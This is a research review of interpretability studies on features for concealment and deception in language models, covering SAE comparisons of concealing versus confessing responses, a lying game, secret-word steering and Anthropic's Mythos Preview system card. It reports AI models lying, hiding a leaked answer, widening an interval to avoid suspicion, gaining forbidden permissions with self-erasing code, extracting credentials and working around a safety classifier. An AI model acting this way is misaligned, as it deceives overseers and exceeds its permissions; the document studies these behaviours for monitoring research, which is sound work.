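In *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. He ran the text of each response through the finished replication, averaged the layer 50 activations over the response's tokens, and passed the average through the Goodfire SAE. He reports that 43 of the SAE's 65,536 features differed significantly between the two groups after correcting for the number of tests.

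Hoffend then read examples that strongly activated some of these features. Feature 6725 activates on stock self-descriptions, such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", that lead away from the question. Feature 53054 activates on responses that praise the question and then move on to generalities without disclosing anything. Both descriptions fit deflection, but Hoffend presents them as shorthand for patterns he noticed, and he did not test them.

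The standardised differences for these two features, 0.27 and 0.15, correspond to AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.54, so neither would be much use as a detector on its own. Hoffend did not test how well the 43 features work together.

In the first of three controls, he repeated the analysis on about 57,000 examples that contrast exploiting a bias with not exploiting it. The concealment features showed no difference (p > 0.5), so they probably don't simply mark whatever the training favoured. They could still mark polite, generic answers. To test that, he would need honest responses with the same stock phrases, such as a truthful answer to a question about what the assistant can do.

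In the second control, Hoffend averaged over the whole conversation instead of the final response, and the effect disappeared. He infers that the pattern is localised in the response. Dilution could also have removed the effect, because the two texts in a pair are identical up to the final response. If that response makes up a tenth of the conversation, the difference between the averages shrinks to about a tenth of its size. Truncation may also have contributed, because the published code for the main analysis keeps only the first 512 tokens of a text. If the control used the same limit, it would have cut off the final response in longer conversations.

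The third control used the original Llama, which has no hidden objective. For feature 53054, the difference between the two groups of texts was 0.0200 in the original and 0.0398 in the trained model, so about half of the trained model's difference must come from the wording of the texts. For feature 6725, the difference was 0.0015 in the original and 0.0122 in the trained model.

### Three stages of training

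In his follow-up, Hoffend ran the same texts through the model from each of the three training stages. For each of four features, the table gives the average activation on concealing responses minus the average on confessing ones. The column for the original Llama comes from his first post.

| Feature | Original Llama | After documents | After exploitation training | After denial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
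| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend suggests that feature 33404 is a crude signal for hiding something. It appeared when the model learned about the biases and faded when the model learned to exploit them. Denial training then taught the model to deflect questions, and the two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, became active. If this is right, the marker of concealment changes when training changes how the model conceals. A monitor that relied on feature 33404 after the first stage would have lost about two-thirds of its signal by the end, and a researcher looking for markers after the second stage would have had no reason to choose either deflection feature.

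The model's behaviour does not fit the first part of this account. Feature 33404 shows its largest difference after the first stage, when the model still revealed its objective under questioning, so the feature's response to these texts was not a sign that the model itself was concealing anything.

Hoffend also writes that the deflection features first emerge after denial training. For feature 53054, this conflicts with his own figure for the original Llama. The feature already distinguished the two groups of texts in that model, stopped doing so after the first stage, and did so again after the third. Feature 57634 likewise started positive, turned negative for two stages, and became positive again. Denial training may therefore have partly restored older patterns.

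### Reading a text and writing one

All versions of the model read the same prewritten responses. The table therefore shows how each version processes text that conceals something, but not what happens inside that version when it conceals something itself.

A researcher can reproduce the activations a model had while writing an answer by later giving the same model the same conversation. The activations will be the same apart from rounding, because in a transformer of this kind the activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. This only works if the model really wrote the answer and the researcher supplies everything that came before it.

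Hoffend gave the model the responses without the questions. "I'm designed to be a helpful assistant" is evasive if the user asked about a hidden goal but candid if the user asked what the system is for, and the response alone doesn't indicate which question the user asked.

The versions he compared also didn't write these responses spontaneously. To produce the concealing ones, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed the model to lie about its behaviour and never to mention reward models or studies about AI. They then filtered the results into pairs for denial training, and the name of Hoffend's dataset indicates that he used these pairs. If so, the concealing texts are mostly lies told on instruction, and they also differ from the confessions in topic, because confessions tend to mention what the instructions prohibited.

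The last column of the table is also harder to interpret because denial training used these same pairs to teach the model to prefer the concealing response to the confessing one. The large differences for features 53054 and 6725 might therefore be smaller on conversations that the model had not seen in training. Hoffend reports that the pattern held across separate releases of the dataset, but he describes no test on conversations from another source.

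Detectors can depend heavily on wording. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes model organisms trained to misbehave without giving any verbal sign of it. On one such model, probes for deliberate underperformance had an AUC of only 0.51, compared with 0.89 in ordinary tests, where the text could contain clues such as the system prompt or the model's reasoning. For biased answers, the AUCs were 0.58 and 0.74. SAE features that respond to stock phrases may have the same weakness as these linear probes. A model that gave specific, plainly worded denials might not activate feature 6725 at all.

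In a better experiment, the researcher would ask every version of the model the same questions and record its activations as it answers. The researcher could also measure the features at the end of the question, before the answer begins, so that the answer's wording could not cause any difference. The finished model almost never reveals its objective, which leaves few candid answers for comparison. To get more, the researcher could ask about topics on which the model has nothing to hide, provided that these questions resemble the others in tone and form.

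### Errors, averaging and the lack of steering

Hoffend describes paired t-tests in his first post, but his code runs independent ones. This probably did little harm, because paired tests would likely give smaller p-values. He lists one feature, number 4028, as significant even though it misses his threshold.

Fewer than 43 features may actually be more active during concealment. Hoffend describes all 43 as more active in concealing responses, but his code counts differences in either direction. Confessions discuss reward models and flaws in training, so at least one feature for these subjects is probably significantly more active in confessions.

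Hoffend averaged the activations before passing them through the SAE, which can erase a feature that is active only briefly. Suppose a feature has an offset of −5, and before the offset it scores 20 on one token of a ten-token response and 0 on the other nine. If the SAE processes each token separately, the feature has a strength of 15 on that one token and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. Averaging first gives a score of 2, which the offset lowers to −3 and ReLU then sets to 0.

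Averaging first therefore favours features that are active throughout a response, such as those for tone, over features that are active only where the response turns away from the question. The average also depends on response length. A ten-token compliment makes up a tenth of a 100-token response but a fiftieth of a 500-token one, and Hoffend reports no control for length.

He did not steer any of the features, so nobody knows whether they contribute to the denials. A direct test would be to remove feature 53054 while the model answers questions about its objective, and count how often it confesses. The test needs to count confessions, not just any change in the answers, because removing a feature for compliments might only remove the compliments.

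The change between stages is the best-supported result. Every stage used the same texts, so differences in wording cannot explain why a feature's value changed between stages. Noise is also an unlikely explanation. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.0065 for feature 53054 and 0.0011 for feature 6725. If the noise was similar at every stage, the increases during denial training were about five and eight times the standard error of the comparison, respectively.

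Training therefore changed how the network represents the same sentences, and a feature that separated concealing from confessing text after one stage did not always do so after the next. Any marker is therefore worth testing again after further training, even if it responds only to wording. The evidence that training strengthened feature 53054 beyond its original level is much weaker, since the rise from 0.0200 in the original Llama to 0.0398 is only about two standard errors.

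These results fill only one column of the heatmap. All the pairs concern one secret in one model, and the two features that Hoffend describes in most detail fit deflection. His data cannot show whether either feature would activate when a model leaves something out of its reasoning or encodes it.

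## A lying game, an insider-trading test and a secret word

Hoffend did not steer his features, but two other small projects steered theirs, with opposite results. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features while a model played a game that rewards lying, and the model kept lying. Lim and colleagues adjusted ten features in a model that was keeping a word secret, and it revealed the word every time. DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran an insider-trading test, in which features chosen without regard to their labels seemed to separate misconduct from compliance.

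### The Secret Agenda game

Secret Agenda is an adaptation of the board game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals and two are Fascists, one of whom is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the players elect the Leader president before ten rounds have passed. The model plays the Leader. Its prompt opens with an instruction, in capitals, to play "ruthlessly to win" and includes a prewritten record of the first five rounds. In the sixth, the model is a candidate and has to give a speech. Two players have just demanded to know its party, and one of them added that lying is illegal. Under the rules, however, nobody enforces this law and the new president can pardon offenders.

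All 38 models lied about their party at least once. A model could do this while lying rarely, because the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lies in one speech out of ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30. Most of the reported rates were much higher, reaching 100% for leading models of the time such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten games, although the researchers lost most of the records of those games. All six models tested on a non-political version about snails and slugs also lied at least once.

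DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that, because the model is instructed to win, the game can't show whether models would lie unprompted. The lie also doesn't mislead the person who wrote the prompt, since the prompt assigns the model its role. The game is still useful for testing features because the model has been told its party, so a false claim to be a Liberal is clearly a fabrication.

### Deception features that stayed quiet

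To examine a model's features during these lies, the researchers used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2. They searched the autolabels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they examined were labelled as deception and betrayal (number 14971), falsehoods in political speech (1741), deception and manipulation (6442), and misinformation in news (10248). All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which may only mean that the keyword searches kept returning them.

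Feature 5665 may have responded to the subject of secrecy rather than to lying. The prompt has the word "secret" in its title, a heading about secret loyalties, and a statement that all roles are hidden. If the feature responded to these, it would be just as active for an honest player. A good control would change only the line that assigns the role. If the model were a Liberal, the sentence "I am a Liberal" would be true, and the rest of the text could stay almost the same. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no such comparison, and they give no activation strengths for any of the five features.

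They also tried the features on a few transcripts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its managers that it had used an insider tip. The four deception features were mostly inactive there too. But Gemma was reading another model's lies, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens when Gemma itself lies.

### Why a deception label is a poor guide to lies

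A deception feature can have an accurate label and still not activate when a model lies. Its autolabel is likely to be based on texts about deception, such as a scene of betrayal or a report on a fraud. The sentence "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception and is false only because of a role assigned much earlier in the prompt, so there is no reason to expect a feature that responds to discussions of betrayal to activate on it.

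The label may also be wrong. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that labels written by people were more reliable than automated ones, but people made mistakes too. When the researchers studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, they could check each feature on every possible problem. They found that they had mislabelled numerous features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected labels to be worse for less precise subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can check every case.

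The four dormant features are therefore good evidence against building a lie detector by searching feature labels, but only weak evidence that Gemma has no feature for its own lies. Such a feature might have a label about something else or be missing from the dictionary.

### Steering a hundred features

For the steering tests, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and an online tool from Goodfire that adjusts a feature from −1, which suppresses it completely, to +1, which activates it as strongly as possible. They picked over 100 features by hand, with labels about deception, lying, scheming, identity and reporting, and ran the snail version of the game. The model, which was the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. When they steered a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at both −1 and +1. In some cases steering changed only the form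 of the lie, and in others the output broke down into repeated phrases such as "I am".

An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. So at least two individual features could change whether the model lied, though one has a label unrelated to honesty. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that some of the features that broke the model's output may have been involved in lying, but were too closely tied to playing the game to remove separately.

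Suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing, which could explain why steering failed to stop the lies. Four deception features were mostly inactive in Gemma, and many of the features in Llama may have been too. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report which of the 100 features were active during the lies, so the failure to stop them may only repeat the finding that labelled features are often inactive.

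As a check on the method, the researchers suppressed a feature for bananas and succeeded in keeping the model from mentioning them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a way to understand why this worked when the deception features did not. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. To find output features, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They then amplify the feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and calculate an output score:

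S = P(with steering) − P(without steering), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A high score means the feature pushes the model towards the listed words.

In samples from two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly as both input and output features. Input features were more common in the first half of the layers, and output features in the last third. Strongly amplifying an input feature for the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying an output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A label based on the texts that activate a feature therefore may not predict what amplifying the feature does.

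Arad and colleagues report that when they discarded features with low output scores, SAE steering was two to three times as effective on a public benchmark as in other researchers' earlier results. In their own runs, the best filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another (1.2 times). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

However, this filter might miss a feature for lying. A feature can promote or suppress words about bananas, but a lie can use exactly the same words as a true statement. A feature that promotes the word "secret" would get a high output score without making the model better at keeping secrets.

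### What the insider-trading heatmaps separate

For their other test, DeLeeuw and colleagues built 149 prompts by combining wording from Scheurer's experiment. They used simple rules to label a compressed 70B Llama model's responses as "engagement" if the model executed a trade, "helpful" if it found a trade but did not execute it, and "refusal" otherwise. Most responses were refusals. The researchers then calculated each feature's average activation for engagement and for refusal, and ranked the features by the size of the difference.

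The two groups contrasted clearly in heatmaps of the top features and in t-SNE plots, which place items with similar activations close together on a flat map. The researchers found similar patterns with SAEs for an 8B and a 70B Llama model. They concluded that unlabelled features, taken together, can distinguish compliance from misconduct even though labelled deception features fail.

The sorting rules group responses by what the model did, not by whether it was honest. A response that made the trade and openly admitted using the tip would count as engagement, while one that declined the trade and gave a false reason would count as refusal. In Scheurer's experiment, the deception came later, when the trader reported to its managers, and the sorting rules do not cover that step.

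The four features that DeLeeuw and colleagues list as most discriminative are labeled as quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions, and code for executing trades. An order to buy shares has to state a quantity, and a refusal is likely to mention the law, so ordinary differences in content could produce the whole pattern. The autolabels are useful here because they suggest this explanation.

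Differences between the prompts could also contribute. The prompts combined phrases in various ways, and some combinations may have made a trade more likely. If the averages included activations from the prompt, features for those phrases would separate the groups even before the model generated a response. The agreement between the two Llama models doesn't help rule this out, since both would respond to the same differences in wording.

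The heatmaps show features on the same 149 examples the researchers used to select them, which exaggerates the contrast. This problem affects the t-SNE plots less because t-SNE does not use the group labels, so the clusters probably reflect some real difference between the responses. To show that the difference involves deception, the researchers would need to compare reports that disclose the tip with reports that hide it, while keeping the trade the same.

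They also didn't test whether the trading features were active during lies in Secret Agenda, or rank unlabelled features on the game. The labelled features therefore failed on one task while the unlabelled features worked on another, and the difference may only show that trading is easier to recognise than lying.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Lim and colleagues, who work at a Singapore government agency for security technology, studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used transcoders instead of SAEs. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An SAE rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLP does, taking the MLP's input x and predicting its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable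 LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same two steps as in an SAE, but they train the transcoder's output, TC(x), to match the MLP's output instead of x:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

A transcoder makes it easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. Each feature has an input direction (a row of W_e), which determines when it is active, and an output direction (a column of W_d), which it adds to the residual stream. On a given token, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by the dot product of its output direction and the later feature's input direction. If the strength is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one's score before ReLU. The dot product is the same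 for every prompt, and only the strength changes.

An attribution graph is a map of such contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the parts of the computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce, and the possible next tokens. Its edges are the contributions between them. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes the acronym of a fictional National Digital Analytics Group. Features for the word "Digital" feed into features for saying a D, and these feed into a feature for saying "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes but still accounts for 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

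A graph is a hypothesis about how the model reached its output, and a review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes intervention experiments as the way to test it. The graphing method also holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. To reveal a secret word, the model has to copy it from earlier in the prompt, and a graph would not show why it did so.

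### Guarding a secret word

Lim and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that give the model a random string to keep secret. In their example, a system message gives the word as xhf2l1jk and adds that "it needs to stay hidden". The user then asks for the word. They labelled responses that revealed the string as non-deceptive and all others as deceptive.

This definition of deception is very broad. It counts "I can't share that" as deceptive, even though a model that gives this reply has openly said it is withholding something. It also counts garbled replies. The model was told to conceal the information, so it disobeys only when it responds candidly.

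The researchers looked for features by making attribution graphs and following the edges from prompt words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" to the output. They noted features along the way whose descriptions concerned secrecy, concealment or negation. They then steered these features and kept those that changed a response from concealing to revealing or the reverse.

The resulting list has 112 entries but only 108 distinct features, because three features appear more than once. Feature 95840, for example, appears as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Eighty-eight of the 108 features are in the first 13 of the model's 36 layers, and many of these are described simply as "secret". Only two of the 108 have descriptions that mention deception, and neither is among the ten features that occurred most often in the prompts.

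These descriptions also rely on autolabels. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, has a page for one of the 163,840 transcoder features in layer 19 of Qwen3-4B. The page lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the author of the explanation, which is based on the feature's strongest activations, and gives no accuracy score. The example texts come from a general collection of documents, which probably contains few cases of an assistant hiding something from a user.

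### What steering the secrecy features did

The main experiment steered the ten most common features together. Negative steering subtracted five times each feature's original strength, which multiplied it by −4, and positive steering added the same amount, which multiplied it by 6.

| Response before steering | Negative steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed the word | 100% revealed it | 50% revealed it |
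| Revealed the word | None concealed it | 21% concealed it |

Damage to the model probably doesn't explain the negative result, because a damaged model might repeat itself or write nonsense but would be unlikely to produce the correct eight-character string. These features, or at least their directions, can therefore affect whether Qwen3-4B withholds the word.

The experiment does not show that the model needs the features to withhold it. Removing a feature would set its strength to zero, whereas a strength of −4x pushes the activation far in the opposite direction, to a value the feature never has in an ordinary run, because ReLU prevents negative strengths. Ameisen and colleagues also steer past zero, but only to −x in their standard tests. Lim and colleagues tried only one steering strength, for lack of time.

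The results of positive steering cast doubt on the idea that these features simply produce concealment. Positive steering made half of the concealing responses reveal the word, and strong steering can reverse its expected effect. Lim and colleagues do not state how many responses concealed the word before steering, but their percentages fit a split of 48 concealing and 52 revealing. If so, positive steering of the "deception" features reduced the number of concealing responses from 48 to 35. The 21% of revealing responses that changed to concealing, as expected, would be 11 responses, and some of these may have counted as deceptive only because the steering garbled the string.

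As a control, the researchers steered 100 random groups of ten features from the rest of their list. The top ten had a larger effect, but they would have had an advantage even if secrecy were irrelevant. This method multiplies a feature's existing strength, so it does nothing to an inactive feature. The top ten were each active in 55 to 95 of the 100 prompts, and the others were, by definition, active no more often. Eight of the top ten are also in layers 23 to 31, near the end of the network, where Arad and colleagues found that features have more influence on the output. The control features come mostly from early layers.

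A fairer comparison used only the top ten features. Two of them, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six of the ten in the graphs. Steering these two negatively revealed the word in all concealing cases, while the 28 pairs of the other eight averaged 45.8%. With positive steering, the figures were 17.3% for these two and 3.7% for the other pairs. This suggests that a few features account for much of the effect. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but ranking a result against only 28 other pairs cannot give one below about 0.03.

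The simplest explanation for the negative result is that steering cancelled the instruction. The search started from words such as "hidden" in the prompt, and the selected features may represent the model's reading of those words. Without that information, the prompt would contain only a word and a request for it, which a helpful model would answer. Testing the features on prompts that use "hidden" when there is nothing to withhold, such as a question about a hidden waterfall, would show whether they respond to the word alone. Another test could give the instruction without words about secrecy, for example by telling the model to answer only questions about the weather.

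### Why the verdicts differ

The results of the two steering studies are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, the active features had labels about secrecy, and the prompts dealt heavily with secrecy. Neither study found that features labelled as deception were reliably active when a model concealed something. Lim and colleagues' "deception features" are mostly features for secrets, hiding and privacy.

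The tasks also differ in how many reasons they give the model to conceal something. In the secret-word prompt, a single sentence tells the model to withhold the word, and the model apparently reveals it about half the time anyway. In Secret Agenda, the instruction to win, the assigned role, the rules and the other players' questions all give the model reason to lie. Suppressing the idea of secrecy would leave most of these reasons in place.

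How the features were selected probably matters even more. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by label and then found that most did not affect lying. Lim and colleagues kept only candidates that changed a response, so every feature on their list had already worked at least once. They do not report how many they discarded. Under their rule, the Llama feature for people falling for trickery would have counted as a deception feature, because turning it up made the model lie. If DeLeeuw and colleagues had reported only features that passed this test, their results would have looked much more favourable.

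Finally, Lim and colleagues intervened more forcefully, steering up to ten active features together in layers from 7 to 31 and pushing them well past zero. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly adjusted single features, from an SAE that covers one layer of a much larger model, and their tool could not suppress a feature below zero. Later layers may have compensated for a change in a single feature.

Running both procedures on the same model and task would help distinguish these explanations. For instance, a researcher could use graphs and a steering filter to select features on some Secret Agenda speeches, then test those features on new speeches and on the secret-word prompts. If the features stopped the lies in the new speeches but did not affect the secret word, they would be specific to that kind of lie. If they worked only on the speeches used to select them, the filter would probably explain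 the positive result.

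## Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview and later models

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave a model a reason to conceal something, through a game, an instruction or special training. In April 2026, Anthropic published evidence from a more natural setting in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report released with the model. The card describes a search for features of deception and rule-breaking in transcripts from the model's training and from coding sessions inside the company. Most of this evidence comes from early versions of the model, whose overly aggressive actions were more frequent and more severe than the final version's.

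### From a feature to a flagged transcript

The researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. They listed concepts to look for, including deception, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find matching features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

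The researchers sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to act as an assistant, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. The pipeline flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection used to establish normal activation levels. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the most concerning clusters themselves.

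Taking the maximum preserves brief activations, which Hoffend's averaging could erase. But longer transcripts tend to have higher maxima. If harmless text pushes a feature over the threshold on one token in 100,000, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false flag, while one of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance. Anthropic describes no adjustment for length.

If the calibration set is typical of training, each feature will flag about one transcript in 100, or 10,000 per million, even when nothing is wrong. The later steps therefore have to filter out most of the false flags. Removing clusters of reading and fiction screens out features that respond only to a topic, but it could also remove a real case that Claude mistook for fiction.

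The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline found, but they never used the activations as a training signal. Training on them might have taught the model to misbehave without activating the features, much as the model in the coin-flip experiment learned to avoid the strings a filter penalised.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, eventually finding the grading criteria. The search commands were visible in the transcript, so the feature was useful for finding this transcript among many others.

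In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug in the training scenario had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid and hid nothing, but Anthropic still worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

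### A workaround that activated secrecy features

One of the internal coding sessions is a better test of what a secrecy feature means. A safety classifier, a separate system that checks the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, but then planned to leave the setting out of the script and add a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the program. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of them. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

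The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions, such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call", suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

An active secrecy feature therefore does not establish strategic deception, because it does not show that the model chose its output to mislead someone. Here it is also unclear who was being misled, since the comment was an open instruction to the user about what to add, and only the classifier could have been evaded.

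The features may also have been responding to the earlier conversation. The plan did not mention a policy violation, but the model had just had an action blocked and agreed with the decision, and attention can carry that information to later tokens. A useful control would have the model write the same comment after being blocked for a trivial reason, such as breaking a formatting rule. If the secrecy features were just as active, they would mark any attempt to get round an obstacle.

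The verbaliser's descriptions do not rule out concealment either. Those that mentioned a legitimate workaround came from when the model was first blocked, whereas the secrecy features were active later, as the model wrote its plan. The two tools therefore examined different activations, and the model could have represented the workaround as both legitimate and secretive.

### Two cover-ups

In rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Anthropic examined two such transcripts and has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

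In the first case, the instructions barred the model from reading database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

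No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval. Comparing moments within a single transcript holds the model and task constant, unlike most of the earlier comparisons. However, the model discussed its problem in its written reasoning, so the features may have been responding to those words. The model concealed the leak from the user, but anyone reading its chain of thought would have seen it.

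In the second case, the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have, using a method that erased itself after running. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active, and the verbaliser described a "cleanup to avoid detection". This internal evidence casts doubt on an explanation that a reader might have accepted, although the model had already called its approach "sneaky".

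### Why amplifying a feature can stop the act

Steering experiments on another session show how hard it is to say what such a feature does. Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but lacked signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active intermittently throughout.

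When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model searched for credentials less often and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model also searched less often, this time because it called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more frequent, while stronger amplification reduced it because the model refused. These reversals appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent.

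Anthropic proposes that such features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. At low strength, the feature makes the model think of the act, and at high strength the disapproval has the stronger effect. To support this, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Their cosine similarity to the feature was only 0.13 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0). Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically score between 0.01 and 0.02, so the resemblance is probably real. But it accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, so most of the direction represents something else.

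Researchers would have concluded that the feature restrains the model if they had only amplified it, and that it drives the misconduct if they had only suppressed it. Researchers therefore need to test steering at several strengths in both directions and distinguish refusals from ordinary work. A dual role might also explain why Lim and colleagues' model sometimes revealed its secret word when they amplified secrecy features.

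The dual role also limits what a monitor can infer. A highly active "risky code" feature might mean that the model is about to take the risk or about to refuse.

In a separate experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers steered the model with many SAE features whose interpretations seemed relevant, and with directions for emotions and personality traits. The three groups that reliably changed the model's behaviour all consisted of emotion or personality directions. Steering towards calm, for instance, made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

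### Effects that changed during post-training

To see how post-training had affected misconduct, the researchers cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had both the original pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most from the pretrained model to the final one, while deception or concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly. The comparison is imperfect because a post-trained model had written the first part of every transcript, which may have made the pretrained model more likely to misbehave.

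The researchers then tried to trace these changes to particular features, with little success. The causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. The researchers also found no clear relationship between the effect of steering a feature and how much its activation had shifted. For example, a feature might make concealment more likely in an early version of a model but have no effect in a later one. An increase in its activation between the two versions would not explain the later model's behaviour.

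Hoffend found that training can change which texts activate a feature, and the Mythos Preview results show that it can also change what the feature does. A feature that controlled concealment in one version may not control it in the next, even if the same texts still activate it. Anthropic does not report how many features changed or by how much. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases was more informative because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

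### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains its verbalisers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first is the verbaliser. It receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token, and it writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error small on average:

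loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. This is the same squared error as in an SAE, but the information has to pass through a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of feature strengths.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the verbaliser and reconstructor first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. The share of variance explained rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

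This training does not directly reward true descriptions. If a passage concerns a historical dynasty, a description that names the wrong king may still lead to nearly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs confabulate, making false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and that further training does not reduce this rate. Claims about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

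These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A description such as "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth", from the leaked-answer case, is a claim about the model's reasoning, and there is nothing comparable to check it against. For this reason, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, does not call even an implausible description false.

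Active SAE features can partly check NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the two generally agree strongly, although the descriptions are often too specific for a broad feature to confirm. Agreement makes it less likely that the verbaliser invented a theme, but it may reflect only the topic, since both tools would detect that a passage is about secrecy regardless of who is keeping the secret.

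Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. They also suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91, computed from the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, a distinction that a monitor reacting to any mention of deception would have missed.

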